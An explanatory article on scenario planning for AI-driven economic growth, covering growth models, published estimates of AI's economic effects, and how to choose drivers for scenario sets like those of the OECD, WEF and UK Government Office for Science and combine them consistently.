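# Scenario planning for AI-driven growth: building, testing and monitoring alternative paths

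## What scenario methods are for, and why they are used for AI and growth

Scenario planning is a family of methods for making decisions about a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write down several possible futures, work out what each would mean for them, and check a decision against all of them. Armed forces, companies and governments have used these methods since the mid-twentieth century. More recently, economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have used them to study how much AI will change economic growth. Published answers range from almost no effect to an economy that doubles every few years.

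### The basic terms

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "output will grow 2% next year", or about how likely it is, such as "there is a 30% chance of a recession". A scenario is an internally consistent description of one plausible future, or of the path to it, that its author does not offer as a forecast. Because a scenario must be consistent, a story in which machines do all office work while firms hire ever more office workers needs an explanation for the hiring before it counts as one.

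A driver is a factor whose course shapes the outcome of interest. For growth, two obvious drivers are the capability of AI systems and diffusion, meaning the share of the tasks AI could do for which people actually use it. The two need not advance together. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, distinguishes the date when someone develops a transformative system from the date when it transforms society. A critical uncertainty is a driver that matters greatly and whose course is highly uncertain, such as AI capability. The number of 40-year-olds in 2040 also matters to growth, but it is not a critical uncertainty because demographers can already count most of them.

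In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can calculate from uncertainties that they cannot. A fire insurer does not know which houses will burn, but knows fairly well what share will. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the right model. AI's effect on growth looks like a case of this. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and that disagreement about the pace of AI progress mattered less. So even if everyone agreed on how capable AI will be in 2035, most of the dispute about growth would probably remain.

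Planners use scenarios for two purposes. Exploratory scenarios start from the present and describe what could happen, such as AI automating half of office work by 2035. Normative scenarios start from a chosen future and work back to the steps that would lead there. For example, a planner might assume that wages have kept pace with output in 2035 and ask what had to happen in 2030. Planners who confuse the two types risk treating a desirable future as a likely one.

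### Where the methods came from

Scenario planning began at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, where the strategist Herman Kahn wrote out sequences of events through which a nuclear war might start and unfold. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) dates its development there to the 1960s and its sustained use at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell to the 1970s. At Shell, Pierre Wack had managers think through a sharp rise in the oil price before the 1973 embargo caused one, and this established the method's reputation in business. The "Shell method" is mostly qualitative, and traditional exercises of this sort produce two to eight scenarios.

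A separate French school, *la prospective*, grew out of the philosopher Gaston Berger's work in the 1950s. Berger treated the future as something people choose and build, which made the school partly normative. Michel Godet later added formal techniques for combining drivers. Most work on AI and growth is closer to the exploratory tradition, but uses an economic model in place of Wack's narratives.

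### The growth economics

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year, and AI could change its level or its growth rate. If a new tool made everyone 10% more productive, growth would be faster while the tool spread and then return to its old trend, leaving GDP permanently higher than it would otherwise have been. If AI made useful ideas arrive faster, the growth rate itself would rise, and the gap between GDP and its old path would widen every year.

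A 2023 projection by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek combines the two effects. As Cunningham (2025) reports in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the projection has AI making cognitive workers 30% more productive. Cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, so this raises the level of productivity by 18% over ten years. Faster innovation also adds one percentage point to annual growth. Together, these effects nearly double productivity in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third at the baseline growth rate of 1.5% a year.

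Small differences in growth matter because they compound. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 35 years at 2% and about 5 years at 15%. Over a 35-year career, output doubles at 2% and grows roughly 130-fold at 15%. Raising growth from 2% to 3%, the average for US GDP since 1947 according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, shortens the doubling time from about 35 years to 23.

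Estimates of AI's effect use several measures of productivity, which readers often confuse. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour, and it usually rises by more than TFP because firms respond to better technology by buying more capital. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), an OECD paper, puts the gain from AI at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of yearly TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of yearly labour productivity growth. Two estimates that agree can therefore appear to differ by about half if one is for TFP and the other is for labour productivity.

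The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calibrates it at about 60% for the United States today. It matters here because machines that replace workers can raise output while wages lag behind or fall.

Most of these models describe the economy as a set of tasks, each done by people or by capital, which includes software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital. If AI affects the economy by making tasks cheaper, a version of Hulten's theorem gives the economy-wide gain as the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on each.

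That multiplication says little about what happens when AI becomes enormously better at some tasks and no better at others. For that, the key number is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, tasks are complements: a faster drafter of contracts is of limited use if nobody has time to negotiate them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, combine tasks with the standard formula

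Y = [ Σ sᵢ · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i and sᵢ is its share of all tasks. At σ = 0.5, the value Korinek, Jones and colleagues use, this becomes Y = 1 / Σ(sᵢ / yᵢ).

If every yᵢ starts at 1 and AI multiplies output in half the tasks tenfold, total output rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. If AI multiplies output in the same half a thousandfold, total output still reaches only 2.0, because the tasks that AI cannot do have become a bottleneck. If all the workers freed from the automated half move to the other half and double what gets done there, the limit rises, but only to 4.

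Economists disagree about whether bottlenecks rule out runaway growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two models. In Jones and Tonetti's model, slowly improving human labour holds growth back even when AI automates both production and research. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, fast enough automation can lead to a singularity despite bottlenecks, meaning that growth accelerates without limit within a finite time. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also derives explosive growth when tasks are strongly complementary. In its model, data improve performance on tasks already automated, allow new tasks to be automated and never wear out.

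*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how the process can fail in AI research itself. Productivity rises sharply on the automated tasks, but the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, so those tasks take up more and more of the cost and eventually limit the overall rate of progress. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how quickly the human-only share shrinks. In the example above, a ceiling of 2 holds only as long as half the tasks cannot be automated. The theory shows what follows from a given speed of automation, so people who accept the same mathematics can expect very different economies if their guesses about that speed differ.

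### How far apart the estimates are

Four estimates show the range. The lowest is Acemoglu's, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), by OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, gives an estimate in the middle. Korinek and Suh's estimate is near the top, as is the one from *GATE* (2025), a simulation model built by the research institute Epoch AI. The growth rates for these last two come from Cunningham's summary.

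| Estimate | Date | Effect of AI | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | At most 0.66% more TFP in total after ten years | AI profitably performs 4.6% of tasks |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points more labour productivity growth a year in the US and UK | 30% to about 60% of firms use AI in core work by 2034 |
| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | Growth of about 18% a year | AI can do every human task within 20 years |
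| *GATE* | 2025 | Growth of about 30% a year | Society invests in AI on the best possible schedule |

Acemoglu multiplies three figures to get his estimate. About 20% of US labour tasks are exposed to AI. AI can profitably perform 23% of those within ten years, a figure he borrows from a study of computer vision. Experiments suggest labour cost savings of 27%, which is 14.4% of total cost after accounting for capital's share. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.23 by 0.144 gives 0.66%. He then lowers this to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He leaves out any effect of AI on science because he thinks large advances of that sort are unlikely within ten years.

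Filippucci and colleagues use much the same framework as Acemoglu, with more optimistic inputs. They assume a 30% gain on each affected task, and exposure that ranges from 10–30% of tasks in farming, mining and construction to 50–80% in finance, software and professional services. Their adoption scenarios follow the historical curves of electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium) and mobile phones (fast). Part of the gap with Acemoglu arises because they measure labour productivity and he measures TFP. Most of the rest comes from larger assumed savings and wider use. Their fast scenario is still cautious in one respect, because only adoption speeds up across the scenarios. The exposure data describe the language models of 2023, with or without extra software built on top, and the scenarios assume that the underlying models never improve, which already looks unrealistic in 2026.

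The high growth estimates come from assuming that AI takes over nearly all tasks. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, measured by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and assume that the complexity machines can handle rises exponentially. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines can eventually perform all of them. Labour then stops being scarce, output grows as fast as people can accumulate machines, and wages collapse. If there are always enough more complex tasks left for people, growth can carry on much as it did over the past century. The difference between these outcomes depends on how tasks are distributed by complexity, which nobody has measured.

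*GATE* adds a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model assumes a planner who chooses the optimal level of investment, which by Cunningham's account was about $25 trillion for 2025, far more than anyone spent. Ege Erdil, the lead author, has said he does not expect growth to average 30% over the next ten years. The model is better read as a description of what could happen if AI automates most work and capital follows without much delay than as a forecast.

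Cunningham's list has fourteen forecasts, published between March 2023 and September 2025. Twelve are at or below 2.8 points of extra growth a year, and the other two are at 18 and 30. The list mixes units and countries, but not by enough to explain a gap that large. The low forecasts mostly estimate growth as firms adopt tools like today's, while the high ones estimate growth if AI can do nearly all the work people do. The average of all fourteen, using the midpoint of each range, is about 4 points, but none of the forecasts supports that number, and it isn't a better estimate for either case.

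### The case for several scenarios, and an objection

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Korinek (2023) uses portfolio theory to argue that governments should not plan for a single future when experts disagree sharply. Investors likewise spread their money when they do not know which asset will do well. He outlines three scenarios: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can) within 20 years, and AGI within five. He gave each a probability above 10% and proposed that policymakers test their economic and financial policies against all three. The five-year scenario is still possible, since its period runs to the end of 2028.

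Katzke (2024) opens *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, the first post in a Convergence Analysis series, with the failures of forecasting. AI experts give widely different answers to the same question, and their answers shift with its wording. One analysis found that the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, though another analysis, of a different set of questions, found more favorable results. In a later tournament on existential risks, AI experts and skilled forecasters argued for months without converging. Katzke argues that these problems arise because forecasters normally begin with a reference class, a set of similar past events, and many questions about advanced AI have none.

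This evidence concerns AI milestones and catastrophes, so it applies only partly to growth. Economists can compare AI with past technologies, and the OECD figures use three of them. But choosing electricity or the mobile phone as the comparison means assuming that AI will spread and behave like a tool, and much of the disagreement between the two groups of forecasts is about whether it will.

Scenarios can be criticised for letting forecasters avoid committing to a forecast. Someone who publishes three futures can hardly be wrong, but a finance ministry still has to put one growth rate in its budget. The same problem arises in Korinek's analogy with an investor who diversifies, since the investor must still decide how much of each asset to hold. Putting the probability of each scenario above 10% rules out very little, and Korinek's use of "baseline" for the 20-year path to AGI hints at a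 forecast without quite making one. Katzke concedes part of the objection, accepting that a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone has to judge which are more likely. Whether to express that judgement as probabilities is separately disputed, and Korinek, Jones and colleagues decline to do so for their three scenarios.

The objection seems right about scenario sets that change no decision, but it is weaker where one policy works well in every scenario, or where a cheap step now keeps an expensive option open. Korinek's example is a small basic income that a government could scale up if wages fell. A ministry can see the value of that without deciding whether AGI is five or twenty years away, although it would still need a rough idea of the odds to decide how much to spend.

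## Choosing the drivers

The choice of drivers determines which futures a set of scenarios can distinguish. If adoption is not a driver, a world where most offices rely on AI and a world where most firms have banned it can end up in the same scenario. Planners usually start from a decision, list the factors that could affect it, and keep as drivers the few that are both important and uncertain.

### From a decision to a short list

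The first step is to write a scoping question that sets the subject and the time horizon. A specific question, such as "How much can the finance ministry safely plan to borrow up to 2035, given what AI might do to growth and tax revenue?", helps people judge which drivers matter. "How will AI affect the economy?" is too broad, because almost anything bears on it. The horizon should depend on how long the decision's effects will last. Scenarios that run to 2030 are long enough for a three-year software contract but not for a school curriculum, since a child who starts school in 2026 will not look for work until about 2040.

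The next step is to make a long list of candidate factors. *The Futures Toolkit*, by the UK's Government Office for Science, recommends a Delphi survey, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously. In the first round, 12 to 16 experts each suggest about ten issues. In the second, they each pick the ten most important from the combined list, and in the third they give each of roughly the top 40% a score out of ten. The manual also borrows an interview question from Shell: if you met a time-traveller who knew how things had turned out, what would you want to know? Someone who answers "whether firms used AI" has probably named a driver.

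A workshop is quicker. In the session that *Driver Mapping* (2024), by the Government Office for Science, lays out, participants brainstorm factors under headings such as political, economic and technological, vote with coloured dots, and place the factors on a matrix. In the Government Office for Science's sample matrix, one axis runs from less to more important and the other from a certain to an uncertain outcome. For the borrowing decision, the ratings might look like this (the scores are invented):

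| Factor | Importance (of 10) | Uncertainty (of 10) | What the ministry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks AI can do in 2035 | 9 | 9 | Keeps it as a critical uncertainty |
| Share of those tasks for which firms use AI | 9 | 8 | Keeps it as a critical uncertainty |
| Saving on each task where firms use AI | 8 | 8 | Keeps it as a critical uncertainty |
| Number of people of working age | 9 | 2 | Uses one projection in every scenario |
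| Which company leads the AI market | 3 | 9 | Drops it |
| Income tax rates | 8 | 5 | Treats them as a policy to test |

Population has the same value in every scenario. Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (2016) recommends looking beyond factors that official projections already cover, such as demography and medium-term economic forecasts. But taking the economic forecast as given would be a mistake here, because growth is what people disagree about.

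Average scores can hide disagreement. If half the panel gives a factor 10 for importance and the other half gives it 2, the average is 6, the same as if everyone had given it 6. The planner should look at the spread and ask the two halves why they differ. For uncertainty, it is probably better to ask each expert for a range than a score, because 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning. The range could be the lowest and highest share of tasks AI could plausibly do in 2035.

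### Defining an axis

A planner turns a driver into an axis by giving it two endpoints, a date, and something observable that shows where a world falls between the endpoints. A good test is to describe a world to two people separately and see whether they place it at the same point on the axis.

"AI adoption, from low to high" fails this test. According to the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), 88% of businesses use AI in at least one function, but only 23% are scaling agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One person could therefore put today's economy near the top of the axis and another near the bottom. A better axis would be "of the tasks AI could do, the share for which firms in this country use it in December 2035, weighted by labour cost, from 10% to 80%". This would take a lot of work to measure,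 but two people who had the data would agree on where the economy sits.

The endpoints should be extreme but plausible, and the planner has to state the baseline they are relative to. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes both ends of six critical uncertainties and scores worlds from 1 to 5 on each. The report warns that a 1 on capability still means AI substantially more capable than today's, which a reader could easily mistake for no progress. The descriptions have no numbers, though, so people could still argue over what counts as a 3. For adoption, the low end is use "skewed towards certain tasks and sectors", and the high end is AI embedded throughout the economy.

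### One driver: the OECD's trajectories to 2030

The simplest design has a single driver. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), orders four scenarios by the pace of progress in the most advanced AI systems. It uses only capability because the OECD's expert group planned to first study how AI may evolve, then use the results in later discussions of its effects on particular sectors, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025).

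Hobbs and colleagues drew on published research, driver mapping, extrapolated trends and interviews with nine experts in computer science or robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked the experts what AI would still be unable to do reliably in 2030, and whether its abilities would improve together. The OECD's expert group then reviewed the scenarios. The evidence goes up to October 2025.

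The paper describes capability using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 meaning human level. The abilities are language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning), knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all of them. The paper also estimates the length of the tasks that AI could complete with at least a 50% success rate in mid-2030, measured by how long they take a human expert.

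| Scenario | Assumed growth in task length | Software task in 2030 | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Doubles, then stops | 4 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 | 2 |
| Progress Continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days | 4 | 3 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | 5 | 4 |

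If progress stalls, AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025. It still makes things up, and people have to write detailed instructions and check the results. Hobbs and colleagues compare this stall to passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant on well-defined jobs that take hours or days, but still struggles to learn new skills after its release. If progress continues, it can complete many month-long professional projects on a computer while people set the direction. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work, though robots still lag in many roles.

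The scenarios have no probabilities attached. The experts' expectations for 2030 fell within the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, although they all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

The task lengths make the levels much easier to check, and one level is already out of date. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which the best models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time by February 2026, the month the paper came out. That is three times the task length that Progress Stalls gives for 2030. The measurements cover only software, and AI could still stall at robotics or at learning on the job, but a planner who uses these scenarios now should raise the bottom of the axis.

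The indicator scores are less useful for telling scenarios apart. Progress Slows and Progress Stalls have the same score on five of the nine abilities. The task length for science questions is longer if progress slows (over a month) than if it continues (one month), which is probably a mistake.

A single axis also puts very different worlds in the same scenario. Hobbs and colleagues write that progress could stall because the technology reaches its limits, because investors withdraw or because governments restrict it. These causes would affect growth differently, since a collapse in investment would reduce output directly. They also accept that rapid progress could coincide with slow adoption, and that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, but they give neither possibility its own scenario.

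Each scenario has two variants, which address one gap. In the variant "Digital-Only AI", for example, AI keeps improving at tasks done on a computer, but its physical abilities stay at their 2024 level. Variants let planners include another driver with little extra work, because they don't have to combine it with every other driver.

### Two drivers: the World Economic Forum's four futures

A two-by-two matrix crosses two critical uncertainties, each with two levels, and treats each of the four combinations as a scenario. The World Economic Forum crosses AI advancement with workforce readiness. AI advancement is the pace and scale of progress in AI's capability and autonomy, which can be exponential or incremental. Workforce readiness is the extent to which workers have the skills for an AI-driven economy, which can be widespread or limited.

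| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI advancement** | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| **Incremental AI advancement** | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

Business executives had a large part in this design. In the Forum's survey of chief strategy officers, 72% named the commercialisation of AI and other new technologies among the trends that would most affect business strategy over five years, and 24% named talent shortages and workforce changes. These figures measure each trend's importance but not its uncertainty. The Forum developed the scenarios' implications through workshops and consultations with strategy officers and other experts. It also cites a survey of over 10,000 executives, of whom 54% expected AI to displace existing jobs and 12% expected it to raise wages.

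In Supercharged Progress, world GDP growth approaches 10% a year and many occupations disappear, but retrained workers find new roles supervising AI agents. Wages still fall in most sectors. In the World Economic Forum's The Age of Displacement, technology performs more than half of all tasks, and nearly 90% in the most exposed sectors. Firms automate because they cannot find skilled staff, and unemployment rises sharply because workers cannot retrain fast enough.

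The slower futures are Co-Pilot Economy and Stalled Progress. In the first, an investment bubble has burst and firms mostly use AI to help workers. Labour productivity grows faster than the 1.5% a year of the early 2020s. In the second, breakthroughs are rare and costly, workers lack the skills to use existing AI, and only a few firms and regions gain much.

Supercharged Progress and The Age of Displacement have equally fast AI but very different unemployment because they differ in readiness, a driver that the OECD's design lacks. A company deciding how much to spend on training needs to consider both scenarios.

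Neither axis has a good measure. The Forum acknowledges that no standard global measure of AI literacy exists. For AI advancement, it uses scores on MMMU, a test that combines images and text. The five best models averaged 84.2 out of a maximum of 100, so exponential and incremental progress could both end in the high nineties.

The four scenarios also leave out some important futures. AI keeps improving in all of them, so none covers a plateau. AI companies lose value in both of the slower futures, so none covers gradual progress without such a fall. The biggest omission, at least for growth, is a future in which AI improves quickly but firms barely use it. Cheap AI agents spread widely in both exponential futures, and in The Age of Displacement attempts to restrict them fail because of competition. A government worried that liability law or a shortage of electricity will hold back adoption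 would find no scenario for this.

### Why growth needs three separate drivers

Growth depends on what AI can do, how much firms use it and how much they gain when they do. These drivers need separate axes because different combinations can produce the same total gain. Acemoglu calculates that gain by multiplying the share of tasks affected by the saving on each. With a saving of 30%, if AI can do 60% of tasks and firms use it for 10% of those, the gain is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 1.8%. The gain is also 1.8% if AI can do only 20% of tasks but firms use it for 30% of those.

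These economies have the same gain so far but very different prospects. Even without further progress in the technology, if firms started using AI for everything it could do, the gain would rise to about 18% in the economy with more capable AI and to only 6% in the other. A finance ministry in the first economy should plan for a possible surge, which it could not infer from GDP figures alone.

The saving needs its own axis because people can use AI heavily and gain little. Hobbs and colleagues cite randomised trials in which coding assistants helped software developers complete tasks 26% faster. In another trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although the developers believed they had sped up. Those trials used older tools, so the numbers are out of date, but they clearly show that using AI doesn't always save time. Bottlenecks can also limit the economic effect, so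 the planner should vary how easily people can work around them. The experts Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed mainly about AI's economic effect, which is a good reason to include this stage.

The drivers affect one another even though they are defined separately. For example, adoption brings in revenue, and AI companies spend some of it on training better models. The planner still needs to record each driver separately to see when one changes without the others.

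### How many drivers, and signs of a bad choice

If each driver has two levels, two drivers give four combinations, three give eight and ten give 1,024. Two-by-two designs are popular mainly because ministers can remember four named futures and argue about them, but these designs also miss a lot. Libarynth's *2x2 Uncertainty*, an entry in a practitioners' wiki, describes the usual practice of keeping the two or three highest-ranked drivers and warns that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present.

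Capability, adoption and savings per task are a reasonable minimum set of drivers for most questions about growth. With two values for each, there are eight combinations, few enough to go through by hand. The planner may be able to drop one driver, depending on the decision. An electricity company, for example, mostly needs to know what AI systems can do and how much people run them, and can largely ignore whether those users profit. The planner should still state a value for the dropped driver, such as "savings stay at 30% in every scenario", so that readers can see the assumption and change it.

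Sometimes two axes are nearly the same driver. To check, the planner can try to write a believable story for each combination where one is high and the other is low. Capability and adoption pass this test. Courts could make firms liable for AI's mistakes and so keep very capable systems out of use, or AI could stop improving while today's tools spread everywhere. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that higher capability brings higher adoption, but accepts that the two could diverge. Capability and spending on AI chips would be a worse pair, because highly capable AI with little spending on chips probably requires a breakthrough in algorithms. If that is the only story anyone can think of, the planner needs only one of the two axes.

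Another mistake is to use an outcome as an axis. A planner who is asking how AI will affect jobs, and who draws an axis from low to high unemployment, has assumed the answer. In its latest scenarios, the Government Office for Science treated labour displacement as a separate driver from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. That works for general-purpose scenarios, but a planner studying employment should derive displacement from the other drivers.

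Workforce readiness is a borderline case. In the Co-Pilot Economy scenario, early job losses lead to more spending on training, so readiness is partly a result of AI's progress. It is also partly a choice. A small company can treat the skills of the national workforce as given, but an education ministry cannot, because its budget helps determine them. The ministry should test its training plans against the scenarios and choose an axis it does not control, such as how quickly employers' skill needs change.

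## Combining drivers into a consistent set of scenarios

Once planners have chosen their drivers and divided each one into levels, they have to decide which combinations to write up as scenarios. Large designs produce thousands of combinations, many of them impossible or nearly identical. Morphological analysis removes every combination that contains an incompatible pair of levels. Cross-impact balances are stricter and keep only the combinations whose levels support one another. Either method can leave more scenarios than anyone will read, so planners also need a way to choose a final few.

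### Morphological analysis

The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to search for new kinds of jet engine. Tom Ritchey later computerised it and applied it to policy problems whose factors nobody can measure well. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the drivers side by side as columns, with each driver's levels underneath.
2. Take each pair of levels from different drivers and ask whether both could hold in the same world at the same date.
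3. Cross out every combination that contains a pair that could not.
4. Treat the remaining combinations as candidate scenarios.

With n drivers of k levels each, there are kⁿ combinations and k² · n(n−1)/2 pairs of levels from different drivers. Five two-level drivers give 32 combinations and 40 pairs, so checking pairs takes more judgements than checking every combination, although each judgement is easier. Six five-level drivers give 15,625 combinations and 375 pairs. At a minute each, a panel would need about 6 hours for the pairs and about 260 hours for the combinations.

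If every driver has k levels, each pair of levels from two different drivers appears in 1/k² of all combinations. Crossing out one pair removes 4% of the futures in a five-level design, but a quarter of them in a two-level design. A planner who uses only "high" and "low" should therefore be fairly sure that a pair is inconsistent before crossing it out.

Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for rejecting a pair: it is logically contradictory, very implausible given what people know about the world, or ethically or politically unacceptable. Logically contradictory pairs are safe to remove, but other experts may dispute a judgement that a pair is implausible. Unacceptability is not a valid reason to reject a pair in an exploratory exercise, because unacceptable things can still happen.

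The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published some of its exclusions, so readers can check them. Its analysts began with 25 factors that could shape advanced AI and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, have agreed binding limits on AI development. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. The Centre lists four exclusions, made for quite different reasons, that together cut these to 210.

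One combination is excluded as logically impossible: a single developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and an American lead over China of less than a year. The exclusion has an exception for an international agreement that changes who develops AI, but it holds only if the leading developer is American. If a Chinese company were a year ahead, America would trail China and both conditions would be met.

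The Centre also rules out as implausible an all-out AI race between the US and China before AI has automated AI research, because it thinks governments would not see enough at stake. That seems too strong. Governments can start a race because they expect a breakthrough, and the US began building an atomic bomb before anyone knew that one would work.

The other two are about relevance. The Centre drops futures where anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It accepts that such futures could happen, but considers misuse more important for policy. The pair it prints is presumably a slip, because it reverses the one described and would delete the misuse scenarios. The Centre also drops futures that have neither automated AI research nor a reliable method for keeping very capable AI working towards its developer's goals. It reasons that the method matters less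 if AI stays less capable. Taken literally, though, this deletes the world of 2025, which had neither. Merging those futures with similar ones would have been better than deleting them.

After the exclusions, the analysts grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types by discussing which differences mattered. Going by the listed exclusions, 210 combinations remained, so they narrowed the set much more by judgement than by checking consistency.

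### The UK's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science first used morphological analysis for AI in 2023, when it prepared scenarios, with advice from over 70 experts, for that November's AI Safety Summit. The analysis covered five drivers: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use and geopolitics. Each had two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the team wrote those up as narratives.

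The published scenarios are less extreme than the grid they came from. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) rates each scenario from 1 to 5 on every driver, and 12 of the 25 ratings are 2, 3 or 4. "AI Disrupts the Workforce", for example, scores 4 on capability and 3 on use. The consistency check covered only the extremes, so it does not strictly apply to these milder versions. This probably matters little, because moderate levels are usually easier to combine than extreme ones.

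The office also deliberately left out any largely benign future, because it wanted difficult tests for policy and most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action, which the scenarios exclude. No scenario in the 2023 set scores above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. A department could use the set to test whether its plans were too relaxed about AI, but not whether they were too cautious.

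In June 2026 the office published five rewritten scenarios with six drivers, including labour displacement, which is now a separate driver. It groups the scenarios by the pace of AI progress, which slows in the first two, continues in the next two and accelerates sharply in the last. A high score for a driver means more of it, so a 5 for access means that many companies compete at the frontier and anyone can afford their systems.

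| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These are the scores in the narratives. An annex to the same report gives Slow Burn 2 for access.

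In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and good data hold AI back after 2028. Firms take it up about as slowly as they took up electricity in the early twentieth century, and few integrate it successfully. AI share prices fall in 2028, which slows UK growth for a while but doesn't cause a recession. By 2030 AI has added only modestly to growth, and job losses are mostly in junior and routine roles.

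Open Frontier has the same capability score but a much bigger economic effect. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come close to the best proprietary systems, so firms can adapt AI to their own needs at little cost. AI spreads as fast as the internet did in the early 2000s, and a sizeable minority of firms build it into their work. Growth rises considerably, as do cybercrime and layoffs in technology, finance and professional services.

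In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. About half of businesses use AI, and they adopted it as fast as people took up smartphones. Most use it to produce more rather than to cut staff, so unemployment stays stable while real wages rise. UK growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s, and the economy could expand by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year.

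In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable and even more widely adopted, yet growth is lower. Most firms automate jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Unemployment reaches recession levels, households cut their spending, and two American companies take much of the profit. Together these effects cancel nearly all the growth expected from the technology.

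In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and unemployment is even higher. But growth reaches post-war boom rates because wealthy owners spend heavily and investment surges.

The contrast between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy is the most useful part of the set for a finance ministry. It shows that a ministry could know how capable AI will be, and even that most firms will use it, and still not know whether tax revenue will rise or fall. Take-Off is harder to reconcile with Transformation Economy. Lost wages depress demand in Transformation Economy but not in Take-Off, and the office attributes the difference partly to profits flowing abroad in Transformation Economy. But the leading AI companies are American in both scenarios, so it is unclear why people in Britain would have so much more to spend and invest in Take-Off.

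The office also describes how each driver tends to affect the others. Higher capability makes people use AI more. But it also tends to lower security, because safety measures lag behind, and people use insecure systems less. Whether higher capability raises or reduces adoption overall depends on which effect is stronger. A list of incompatible pairs cannot settle this, since none of the pairs involved is impossible.

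### Cross-impact balances

In 2006, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published cross-impact balance, a method for weighing how drivers influence one another. Experts score these influences pair by pair, and the analyst keeps the combinations whose scores are internally consistent (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026, *Polyscene*).

The scores usually run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no direct influence. To test a combination, the analyst takes one driver at a time and adds up the scores that each of its levels receives from the levels of all the other drivers. If zᵢ is the level of driver i in the combination, the total for level l of driver j is

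B_j(l) = Σ s(zᵢ → l), summed over every driver i other than j,

where s(zᵢ → l) is the experts' score for the influence of zᵢ on l. The combination is consistent if, for every driver, the level it contains has a total at least as high as any other level of that driver. Economists will recognise the idea of an equilibrium. In a consistent combination, the influences on each driver do not favour moving it to another level.

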